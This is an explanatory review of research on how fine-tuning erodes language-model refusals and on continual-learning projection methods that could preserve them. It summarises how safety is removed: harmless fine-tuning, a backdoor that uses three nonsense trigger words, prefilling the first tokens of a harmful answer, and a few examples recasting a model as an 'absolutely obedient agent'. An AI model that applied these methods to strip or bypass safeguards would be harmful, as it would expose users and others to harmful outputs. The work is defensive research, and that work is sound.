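# What the continual learning record predicts for preserving safety by constraining updates

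## Why further training erodes safety, and the case for treating it as forgetting

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train one model on a sequence of tasks without losing what it learned from the earlier ones. A neural network trained on a new task often loses most of its skill at the previous one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but further training often weakens those refusals, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Since 2024, some researchers have applied continual learning methods to this problem. If the weakening is a form of forgetting, the long record of attempts to prevent forgetting should let us predict which safety protections will hold and how others will fail.

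### How training changes a model

A network's behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts them by gradient descent. The trainer runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. Every weight then takes a small step the other way:

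$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The formula uses data only from the current batch, so a step can change a weight that also matters for something the network learned earlier, which makes forgetting possible.

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, typically examples of good refusals and human judgments about which of two answers is better. A developer or customer may then fine-tune the model, or train it a little more on a narrow dataset such as medical questions or company code.

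Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Even so small a correction may erode safety, because LoRA limits how many independent directions the correction can use but not which ones, and those it uses may be the ones that refusals depend on.

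Any remedy for forgetting faces a trade-off between stability (keeping old behavior) and plasticity (learning something new). Freezing every weight gives perfect stability but prevents all learning, while ordinary fine-tuning is near the opposite extreme.

### Why a safety result needs two numbers

Researchers usually test safety behavior by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and having a second model judge the answers. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model answers harmfully. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%, so a proper test also measures the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. These harmless requests are usually chosen because they look dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process".

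Real models start from very different places on these two scales. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured two popular open models before any further training. Mistral-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 52.1% and an over-refusal rate of 13.0%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 5.8% and 72.4%. A method that preserved either model's behavior perfectly would thus preserve a Mistral that complies with half of all harmful requests, or a Llama that turns away most harmless but suspicious-looking ones. (The choice of prompts matters a great deal here. On XSTest, another list of harmless requests that look unsafe, both models refused just 4.8%.)

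### What harmless data does to refusals

This line of work began with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which took two models that refused nearly all of 330 harmful instructions and trained them for one pass over Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers. The share of instructions whose responses received the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, did nearly as much damage. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made things worse.

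Later work has reproduced the effect on newer models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama and a Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same effect for two models trained with LoRA on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, though safety fell less than with openly harmful data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest increases in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Attack success rates rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after training on 100 harmless examples, while accuracy in the comparison run on science questions fell by only about 10%.

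Further training does not erode safety uniformly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models on harmless datasets for five passes each. On the tasks with checkable answers, safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was safer, and only the smallest model was worse on average. Some of the apparent erosion was measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. The cruder method of matching stock refusal phrases can also exaggerate erosion, because it undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models (*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive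 Domains*, 2026).

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, sometimes severely, but not always. A claim that some method preserved safety therefore means little unless ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same data made it less safe.

### Safety training as task one

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, state the analogy with forgetting formally. Safety training is the first task and the customer's data is the second. Let θ_safe be the weights after safety training and θ* the weights after fine-tuning. The aim is to fit the customer's data while keeping

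$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^*) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where L_safe is the loss on the safety examples. A third or tenth fine-tuning run simply adds more tasks to the sequence. Seen this way, the standard remedies for forgetting carry over with almost no translation. A trainer can penalize changes to the weights that matter most for refusing, mix stored refusals into the new data, train the model to match its own earlier outputs, or strip from each update the part that would disturb refusals. Alssum and colleagues tried several such methods and measured lower attack success rates than with ordinary fine-tuning. That is encouraging, but it says little about mechanism, because holding a model close to its earlier self would help against almost any cause of erosion.

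Fraser and colleagues tested this more directly. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The model had almost nothing new to learn, and it lost far less safety than when it was fine-tuned in the same way on the datasets' original answers. The forgetting account predicts this result, because damage should grow with the distance between the new data and what the model already does. But the experiment doesn't rule out a second explanation, which Qi and colleagues offered in 2023, that being helpful and being harmless are inherently in tension. A dataset made up entirely of requests and compliant answers may teach a model to comply. The new task would then contradict the safety training, rather than only interfere with it as the forgetting account assumes.

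If contradiction were the main cause, the training examples whose gradients most oppose the safety gradient should do the most damage. Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with safety, those that conflicted least and a random selection, and all three broke safety to a similar degree. Safety can therefore collapse without open conflict, which weakens the tension account, at least in its simplest form. It also suggests that removing only the openly opposing part of each update may not be enough to protect safety.

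It is unclear what "forgetting" means here, because the lost behavior is often still in the model. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an "absolutely obedient agent", and its refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful instructions paired with refusals then brought the rate back to about 99%. Ten examples are very unlikely to have taught safety from scratch, which suggests that the model had retained it.

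The same researchers found the pattern in a setting unrelated to safety. They taught a model facts about invented people, then trained it on new people, and its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Retraining on half of the old questions restored nearly all of its accuracy on the other half, even though the retraining data did not contain those answers. Guo and colleagues reached a similar view of refusals by looking inside a fine-tuned model. The signal for refusing still rose from layer to layer, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it.

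This supports the analogy more than it weakens it, because ordinary forgetting in language models also seems to be largely a loss of access to what the model has learned. But it means that the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it needs protecting more than knowledge about harm does.

### Where the analogy strains

If a network's first task was to classify birds, a few thousand held-out photographs can settle whether it still can, because the aim was average accuracy on such photographs. Safety has to hold for requests that nobody wrote down, including those from people searching for one that works, so a small average drop in safety on known prompts can hide a complete failure elsewhere. Qi and colleagues deliberately built an example by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of ordinary refusals and harmful examples that all ended in the same three nonsense words. The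 model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the standard 330 instructions and 63.3% when the three words were added. Harmless data will rarely plant a trigger like this, but the case shows that a model can do well on a fixed test and still be unsafe on prompts outside it. A constraint built from a fixed set of prompts can miss the same kind of failure.

The original safety data is often missing as well. The provider of a fine-tuning service has its own safety data, as Alssum and colleagues assume, but someone who downloads an open model usually gets only the weights. Meta, for instance, never published Llama-2's alignment pipeline. This problem looks easier to solve than the last, since Zheng and colleagues restored safety with refusals the model had written before the damage. But such substitutes cover only the requests someone thought to include.

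Safety training may also be shallow, mostly affecting the first few tokens of a response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their counterparts without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that the two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Refusals from Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the version without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

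Shallow alignment would explain why so little training does so much damage. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples shifted the first tokens most, and six gradient steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) uses the same idea to explain why such losses are easy to reverse.

It also suggests that only a small part of the model's behavior may need protecting. Qi and colleagues added a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens much less. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate reached 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. On math problems, the penalty had less room to improve safety and reduced task performance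 more, with accuracy at 37.4% compared with 41.7% under ordinary fine-tuning.

However, a constraint can preserve only what safety training put there. If the model's refusals are shallow, then even when they are perfectly preserved, it will still comply with a harmful request once somebody supplies the first five words of its response. Shallowness seems to depend on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the safety examples in stages nearly tripled the suppression of harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens. A model trained that way would have better safety behavior for a constraint to protect, and probably more of it.

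The last objection holds that safety training works against a standing pull. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to their pretrained behavior. They treat a model as a compressor of three datasets: a huge one from pretraining, a small one from alignment, and a still smaller one that disturbs the other two. As the third grows, the model fits both of the others less well, and the fit to the alignment data worsens faster by a factor of roughly

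$$k = \frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

which may run to several orders of magnitude. In their experiments, models that had trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost safety faster when they then trained on unsafe ones. The effect grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining.

If this is right, the first task in the analogy is unusual, because a bird classifier has no earlier state that it keeps returning to. But there are reasons to discount the result here. The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, whereas in fine-tuning the pretraining data is gone. The experiments on lost safety used unsafe data, the direct opposite of the safety training, so they do not show what harmless data would do. And any pull toward the earlier state must act through the gradients of the new examples, as *Continual Safety Alignment via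 Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) in effect assumes when it identifies high-gradient examples as the ones that set off the reversion. A constraint on updates applies to those gradients like any others. Elasticity may therefore make safety harder to preserve by constraining updates, especially over many runs, but it does not make it impossible.

### What a constraint could and could not do

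The analogy with forgetting is good enough to work with, although safety training, the "first task", has no complete test set and may affect only the first few tokens of a response. It suggests computing each update as usual, removing the part that would disturb refusals, and applying the rest. Continual learning researchers call this projection.

Projection can help only if the trainer chooses to apply it. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can build it into the service. Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals will leave it out, and the developer of an open model can only ask for it in a license. Projection therefore protects against accidents by people who want to keep a model safe while teaching it something else.

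Those people need to find out whether a constraint on updates keeps safety behavior intact through one fine-tuning run, and whether it still does so after many runs, each starting from the model the previous one produced.

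## How projection keeps an update from changing old behavior

Projection relies on the fact that the gradient for a training example points along that example's input. We can see why in a single linear layer, the type of layer that holds most of a language model's weights. A linear layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, usually through a fixed nonlinear function.

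### From the gradient to the constraint

Suppose the layer should output y when it receives x, and the loss is half the squared error. Then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Wx - y\rVert^2, \qquad \nabla_W L = (Wx - y)\,x^\top = \delta x^\top$$

Here δ is the error, with one entry for each output of the layer. Each row of the gradient is x multiplied by one entry of δ, so each row of W moves along the line of x, and δ determines only how far it moves and whether it moves forward or backward. A different loss function changes only δ. The gradients in a batch add up, so each row of the total is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs and therefore lies in their span. As Saha, Garg and Roy point out in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021), the same holds for any linear layer inside a deep network, where x is the input to that layer and δ is the error signal coming back from the layers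 above.

When an update ΔW changes a layer's weights W, the layer's output on an old input x changes by ΔWx, because (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx. If every row of ΔW is orthogonal to x (their dot product is zero), the change is zero, however large the update. The updates that satisfy ΔWx = 0 for every old input make up the null space of those inputs. To stay inside it, a trainer can compute the gradient as usual and subtract the part in the span of the old inputs.

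A layer with two inputs and one output has only two weights, so the arithmetic fits on a few lines. Let the old input be (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let a new example produce the gradient (2, 0). (An input of (1, 0) with an error of 2 would do so.) The dot product of the gradient with the old input is 1.2, so

$$(2,\,0) - 1.2 \times (0.6,\,0.8) = (1.28,\,-0.96)$$

The result is orthogonal to the old input, since 1.28 × 0.6 − 0.96 × 0.8 = 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary step would have changed the old output by −0.12, while the projected step leaves it unchanged.

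Projection slows learning on the new task. The projected gradient has length 1.6, or 80% of the original. For a small step, the drop in the new loss is proportional to the dot product of the step with the original gradient, which is 4 for the ordinary step and 2.56 for the projected one, so projection keeps 64% of the first-order progress. That share depends only on the angle between the new input and the old one. If the new input had been (0.8, 0.6), which is much closer to the old one, projection would have kept about 8%.

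Projection slows learning, but repeated projected steps can still remove the new error completely, though the weights have to move 2.5 units instead of 2. The new task becomes impossible to learn only when its inputs have no component outside the protected directions.

### Gradient Projection Memory, step by step

A real layer may receive millions of old inputs, which together may span every available direction. Protecting all of those directions would leave none for learning. Gradient Projection Memory, proposed by Saha and colleagues, therefore protects only the directions that account for most of the old inputs' magnitude.

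The trainer learns the first task without any constraint, then runs a small random sample of its examples through the finished network. The samples in the paper ranged from 100 to 300 examples. For each layer, the trainer records the inputs that reach it, known as activations, and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix R. A singular value decomposition then factors this matrix:

$$R = U\Sigma V^\top$$

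The columns of U are mutually orthogonal directions of length 1, sorted by importance. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ measure how strongly the recorded inputs point along each one. Their squares add up to the total squared length of the inputs, often called their energy. The trainer keeps the smallest number k of directions that reaches a chosen share ε of that energy:

$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2 \;\ge\; \varepsilon \sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

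For instance, if the singular values are 9, 3 and 1, the energies are 81, 9 and 1. The first direction has 89% of the total energy and the first two have 99%, so a threshold of 0.95 keeps two. The k directions kept form the columns of a matrix M, which span the protected subspace for that layer.

During the second task, the trainer strips the protected component from every gradient before taking the step:

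$$\nabla_W L \;\leftarrow\; \nabla_W L - (\nabla_W L)\,M M^\top$$

In the example with two weights, M was the single column (0.6, 0.8). Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, work the same way, with image patches as the inputs.

When the second task is finished, the trainer records a new matrix of activations, R₂, and removes what M already covers:

$$\hat R_2 = R_2 - M M^\top R_2$$

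A decomposition of this remainder supplies candidate directions that are all orthogonal to the existing ones. The trainer adds as many as it takes for the old and new directions together to hold the required share of the second task's energy:

$$\lVert M M^\top R_2\rVert_F^2 + \lVert (\hat R_2)_k\rVert_F^2 \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\lVert R_2\rVert_F^2$$

Here ‖·‖_F² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and (R̂₂)ₖ is the part of the remainder along its k strongest directions. The trainer adds the new columns to M, discards the activations, and repeats the cycle for the third task. Each added column permanently reduces the space left for later updates.

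The threshold ε sets the balance between stability and plasticity. Saha and colleagues used values between 0.95 and 1, and in some experiments raised ε slightly with each task. They call the change in a layer's output on an old input (ΔWx) the interference activation. As they raised ε, the interference activations clustered more tightly around zero.

However, an energy threshold protects inputs on average, so an unusual input can be left unprotected. If one of 100 recorded inputs of equal length is orthogonal to the other 99, it carries 1% of the energy, and a threshold of 0.95 may leave it with no protection. This is a problem for refusals, because the prompt that matters may be a rare one.

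### What other projection methods store and guarantee

Gradient Projection Memory is one of several methods that alter an update before applying it. These methods differ in what the trainer must keep from earlier tasks and in what the altered update leaves unchanged.

| Method | Kept from earlier tasks | What the constraint protects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Episodic Memory | Examples | Average loss on each old task's examples, which should not rise in a small step |
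| Orthogonal Gradient Descent | One gradient of the whole network per chosen example | Selected outputs on those examples, while the weights stay near their old values |
| Orthogonal Weights Modification | One projector matrix per layer | Each layer's output on averages of old inputs, approximately |
| Adam-NSCL | One covariance matrix per layer | Each layer's output on old inputs, approximately |
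| Gradient Projection Memory | Main input directions per layer | Each layer's output on the part of old inputs that the threshold covers |
| O-LoRA | Earlier adapters | Separation between the output directions of old and new adapters |

Gradient Episodic Memory is the oldest of these and the most permissive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, keep some examples from every old task and, at each step, compute the loss gradient gₖ on task k's examples at the current weights. If the new gradient g has a dot product of zero or more with every gₖ, a small step should not raise any old loss, so they apply g unchanged. Otherwise they replace it with the nearest vector that meets the condition:

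$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \tilde g, g_k\rangle \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } k<t$$

GEM solves an equivalent problem with one unknown per old task, whereas the original problem has one per weight (about 1.1 million in the image network GEM was tested on). Recomputing every old task's gradient at every step takes the most computation. *Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning* (2019) compares GEM with a later version, A-GEM, which uses a single gradient averaged over a random sample of all the old examples.

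Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose an inequality constraint so that old losses could fall as well as stay level, which lets a new task improve performance on an old one. But the inequality gives weaker protection, because an average loss can hold steady while some examples get worse, and any gradient that does not directly conflict with those of the old tasks is left unchanged. The second weakness looks serious for refusals, since the harmless examples in Guo and colleagues' test broke safety regardless of how much they conflicted with it.

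Orthogonal Gradient Descent replaces the inequality with an equality and changes which gradients the trainer stores. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, note that the gradient of the loss is the gradient of the network's outputs multiplied by the error. Once a network fits an example well, the error is close to zero, and the loss gradient carries almost no information about what to protect. (A model that already refuses a request with near certainty would have this problem.) They therefore store gradients of the outputs themselves, usually the score of the correct class. A standard procedure, Gram–Schmidt, turns these into mutually orthogonal vectors vᵢ, so that subtracting one component after another never removes the same part twice:

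$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{\langle g, v_i\rangle}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\, v_i$$

They also prove that the projected step still points downhill on the new task. Its first-order progress equals the squared length of the projected gradient, so the progress can shrink to zero but cannot turn negative. In the example above, it is 1.6 squared, or 2.56.

In its original form, the method needs too much storage for large models. Its memory use grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights (*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, 2026). For a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task for a small digit classifier. Storing 200 for the larger model would take 3.2 terabytes per task.

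The guarantee also holds only near the old weights. The stored gradients were computed there and become less accurate as the weights move, which is why large learning rates hurt the method. A constraint on layer inputs avoids this approximation, because an update with ΔWx = 0 leaves the layer's output for x unchanged at any step size. Saha and colleagues, who used this constraint, needed about 400 times less memory than Orthogonal Gradient Descent on a sequence of digit tasks with scrambled pixels.

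Projecting on inputs was already three years old by then. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, proposed Orthogonal Weights Modification, which multiplies each layer's update by the projector

$$P = I - A(A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1}A^\top$$

where the columns of A are the old inputs and α is a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved. The trainer never has to store A. Starting from P = I/α, each batch with average input x̄ changes the projector by

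$$P \leftarrow P - \frac{P\bar x\,\bar x^\top P}{1+\bar x^\top P\bar x}$$

which produces the same matrix up to a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb.

Both shortcuts weaken the protection. With one old input of length 1, the projector leaves a fraction α/(1 + α) of the component it should remove, or about 9% when α is 0.1. Averaging can weaken the protection more. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (0.5, 0.5), and a weight change of (1, −1) is orthogonal to that average, but it raises the output on the first input by 1 and lowers the output on the second by 1. Other batches will usually have different averages, which close some of these gaps. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports a flaw in the method's derivation and a considerable gain in accuracy from fixing it.

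Adam-NSCL stores a summary of the inputs themselves. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), each layer keeps the matrix C, the average of xxᵀ over all old inputs. C has the same null space as the full collection of inputs, but its size stays fixed however many examples the trainer adds. A decomposition of C then gives the directions with the smallest singular values. If U₂ holds those directions as columns, the trainer replaces a proposed update G with

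$$\Delta W = G\,U_2U_2^\top$$

In *The Ideal Continual Learner*, Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023) describe this method and Gradient Projection Memory as complementary forms of the same idea, since this one finds the free directions and Gradient Projection Memory stores the protected ones.

One practical difference between the two methods is the optimizer. Most language model training uses Adam or a relative of it, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. That rescaling can undo a projection. For example, Adam's first step on the projected gradient (1.28, −0.96) is proportional to (1, −1), whose dot product with the old input (0.6, 0.8) is −0.2 instead of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore apply Adam first and project the result. Adam turns the raw gradient (2, 0) into (1, 0), and projection turns that into (0.64, −0.48), which is orthogonal to the old input. Saha and colleagues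 avoided the problem by training with plain gradient descent. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, causes the same problem unless the trainer projects it too.

Adam-NSCL and Gradient Projection Memory also differ in how they treat small amounts of old data. In Adam-NSCL, C is an average over all examples so far, so each new dataset dilutes the earlier ones. If 1,000 safety inputs come first and 99,000 customer inputs follow, a direction that only the safety inputs use ends up with 1% of its former singular value, and may drop into the set that Adam-NSCL treats as free. The proportions would not matter with a true null space, as Peng and colleagues note, but the directions in U₂ are only approximately unused. Gradient Projection Memory, by contrast, never removes a stored direction.

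Later work has tried to choose the approximate null space better or to limit the damage it allows. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) looks for a low-rank space that the approximate null spaces of earlier and current tasks share, and adds distillation. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) confines updates to an approximate null space and also controls their size, which gives an explicit bound on interference. The reasoning behind such a bound is short. If an update uses only the free directions, then for every recorded input x

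$$\lVert \Delta W x\rVert \le \sigma_{\text{free}}\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert$$

where σ_free is the largest singular value among those directions in the matrix of recorded inputs, and ‖ΔW‖ is the most that the update can stretch any vector of length 1. A trainer can therefore reduce the leak by protecting more directions or by keeping the total change small.

All of these methods need old data at some point, if only to record activations, which is a problem when the original safety data is missing. *Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this requirement by decomposing the current weights instead of the old inputs, and training only in directions where the weights are weakest. But this gives up the guarantee that old outputs stay the same. For example, if the weights are (0, 1), the method would allow training to change the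 first weight because it is zero. Any change to that weight would alter the output for the old input (0.6, 0.8).

### Orthogonal adapters for language models

The best-known orthogonal method for language models constrains LoRA adapters directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, introduced O-LoRA, which gives each task t its own adapter, ΔW = AₜBₜ, and freezes the earlier ones. While training the new adapter, it adds a penalty on the overlap with each old one:

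$$\lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert A_i^\top A_t\rVert_F^2$$

One hypothesis is that an old adapter captures the main gradient directions of its task. If so, the trainer doesn't need to store any gradients.

This constraint does not stop a new adapter from changing the layer's output on old inputs. Bₜ multiplies the layer's input, and Aₜ maps the result to a change in the output. The penalty acts on A, so it separates the directions in which the adapters change the output, but it does not make BₜX small on old inputs X. For example, suppose two adapters share B = (0.6, 0.8) and have A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1) as columns. The overlap between A₁ and A₂ is zero. On the old input (0.6, 0.8), the first adapter contributes (1, 0) to the output, and the second now adds (0, 1), a change as large as the first adapter's contribution. Later layers may be unaffected by that change, but the penalty does not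 ensure this.

O-LoRA did help in practice. On a standard sequence of text classification tasks, T5-large reached an average final accuracy of 43.7% with one adapter trained on every task in turn, 66.4% with a new adapter for each task but no penalty, and 75.8% with new adapters and the penalty. More than two thirds of the gain therefore came from giving each task a separate adapter.

O-LoRA also would not protect the refusals in a downloaded chat model, because they are stored in the full weights and there is no safety adapter for a new adapter to avoid. It would protect the second customer's adapter from the third's, but either adapter could still change the refusals.

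Constraining the input side fixes the mathematical problem, because if the rows of Bₜ are orthogonal to every old input x, then AₜBₜx = 0 whatever values Aₜ takes. Liang and Li's InfLoRA (2024), a method for image classifiers, uses an approximation of the old input space to choose a Bₜ that approximately satisfies this condition before training, then trains only Aₜ. Projecting only the gradients of an ordinary LoRA adapter is not enough, because LoRA normally starts the input-side matrix at random values that already overlap with the old inputs. The trainer has to project those starting values too.

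Recent methods differ in whether they apply the constraint on the output side or the input side. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) builds on O-LoRA and keeps the orthogonality on the output side, although its description of the constraint swaps the letters A and B. Hu and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning*, return to the input side. They freeze a language model and keep training the small network that converts image features into a form the model can use. For each linear layer of that network, they maintain a matrix like C and project gradients away from its leading directions. They claim only that old outputs stay approximately the same when the old features lie mainly in the protected subspace.

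### When the protection is exact

Peng and colleagues analyze an idealized learner that keeps every set of weights that solves all the tasks so far, and picks from among them when the next task arrives:

$$\mathcal K_t = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{w\in\mathcal K_{t-1}} L_t(w)$$

If at least one set of weights solves all the tasks perfectly, this learner never forgets. Storing such sets is hopeless for a deep network, but in linear regression projection does the job. There, any two solutions of the old tasks differ by a vector orthogonal to all the old inputs. Let the columns of K be an orthonormal basis for those orthogonal directions, and let h be the gradient on the new task. The projected step

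$$w \leftarrow w - \gamma\,KK^\top h$$

never leaves the set of old solutions, and with suitable step sizes γ it converges to the best solution of the new task within that set.

Projection keeps old outputs fixed whether or not the tasks are compatible, and whether or not those outputs were any good. Compatibility determines only whether the new task can be learned. Peng and colleagues give a failure case in which two tasks have parallel solution sets that never meet, as happens when they require different answers to the same input. The learner then keeps its first answer forever. In the example with two weights, a new target for the old input (0.6, 0.8) produces a gradient along (0.6, 0.8), and projection removes all of it.

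This resistance to change is useful if a customer's dataset contains a harmful request with a compliant answer, but it would also make false refusals harder to correct.

Exact protection is possible even in a nonlinear network. In the Adam-NSCL paper, Wang and colleagues prove that a deep network's outputs on old data stay the same if every update to every layer satisfies ΔWx = 0 for all the old inputs x to that layer. The first layer receives the same old data as before, and the constraint keeps its output the same, so the output of the nonlinear function that follows doesn't change either. The second layer then receives exactly the inputs that its own constraint covers, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. The argument also works for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, because its attention mechanism combines the outputs of linear layers by a fixed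 formula.

The premise that a useful null space exists does fail in deep networks. A transformer layer receives one input vector per token, so 1,000 safety prompts of 50 tokens each supply 50,000 vectors. If the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, these vectors will very likely span every direction, in which case the only update with ΔWx = 0 for all of them is ΔW = 0. Wang and colleagues found many small singular values in an image network trained on ImageNet, but they consider it unrealistic to expect any that are exactly zero. The directions they treated as free accounted for less than 5% of the total of the singular values in every layer. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual learning methods, describes Adam-NSCL's projection as strictly avoiding interference, but this is true only of an exact null space, and Adam-NSCL uses an approximate one.

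If an update even slightly changes one layer's output on an old example, the next layer receives an input that its constraint was not built for, and even a perfect projection there no longer guarantees the old output. Zeng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their largest experiments by training only a small classifier on top of a frozen network, whose features could not change.

The constraint must also cover every parameter that changes. A bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output, acts like a weight whose input is always 1, so changing it moves the output on every example, old or new. Saha and colleagues used no biases and froze the parameters of their normalization layers after the first task. In most of their experiments, each task had its own output layer, which they left unconstrained. A language model uses one output layer for all tasks, so a trainer would have to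 freeze it or project its updates too. LoRA makes this easier because it usually leaves biases, normalization and the output layer frozen.

Even then, the constraint exactly protects only the recorded inputs and, within each layer, their weighted sums. A language model's output is fed back to it as input, so each new token produces new activations. If the trainer records activations only on harmful prompts, the constraint preserves the probabilities for the first token of the response but not necessarily for the second. Recording activations on the refusals too extends the protection to the rest of the response in those conversations. A reworded request gets the same protection only if its activations fall inside the protected subspace at every layer, which the linear theory does not guarantee.

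## How protected directions use up a network's capacity

The inputs to a layer have a fixed number of independent directions, equal to the layer's input width. Gradient Projection Memory protects more of them after each task and never releases any. If a layer takes 100 numbers as input, its matrix M of protected directions can have at most 100 columns. Once it has all 100, MMᵀ is the identity matrix, and for every possible gradient the projection rule gives

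$$\nabla L - (\nabla L)\,MM^\top = \nabla L - \nabla L = 0$$

The layer's weights then stay as they are, whatever the new data and however long the training.

### How fast the space fills

Saha and colleagues compared the memory their method had used by the end of each experiment with the maximum it could use, which it would reach if it protected every direction in every layer.

| Task sequence | Tasks | Share of maximum memory |
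|---|---|---|
| Groups of classes from CIFAR-100 | 10 | about 55% |
| Digits with scrambled pixels | 10 | 69% |
| Groups of classes from miniImageNet | 20 | 76% |
| Five different datasets | 5 | 78% |

The last two experiments used nearly the same network, so their results are easy to compare. Each miniImageNet task took up less than 4% of the maximum on average, while each of the five datasets (small photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers, letters and clothing) took up about 16%. The five datasets took up more despite having a lower energy threshold, which should have reduced the number of stored directions. The miniImageNet tasks took up less because the method adds directions only for what M does not already cover, and groups of similar photographs share much of their structure.

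The scrambled digits show how a layer fills when tasks have completely unrelated inputs, because each task rearranges the same 784 pixels at random. The first task needed 81 of the first layer's 784 directions. If the protected subspace already covers a fraction f of the layer, and a later task's inputs point at random relative to it, that task should need about 81 × (1 − f) new directions. This predicts 73 for the second task and 28 for the tenth, and the actual numbers were 71 and 31. The layer therefore fills more slowly with later tasks, but only because a growing share of each one lies in protected directions, where the layer can no longer learn.

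A layer can be full even when these percentages are below 100%. A layer's maximum memory grows with the square of its width, so the first layer of the digit network accounts for 97% of the total. The second layer, which has only 100 input directions, was full after the sixth task and could no longer change. The network still learned the remaining four tasks and finished with an average accuracy of 93.9%, presumably because the first layer could turn each new scrambling into features that the frozen second layer already handled.

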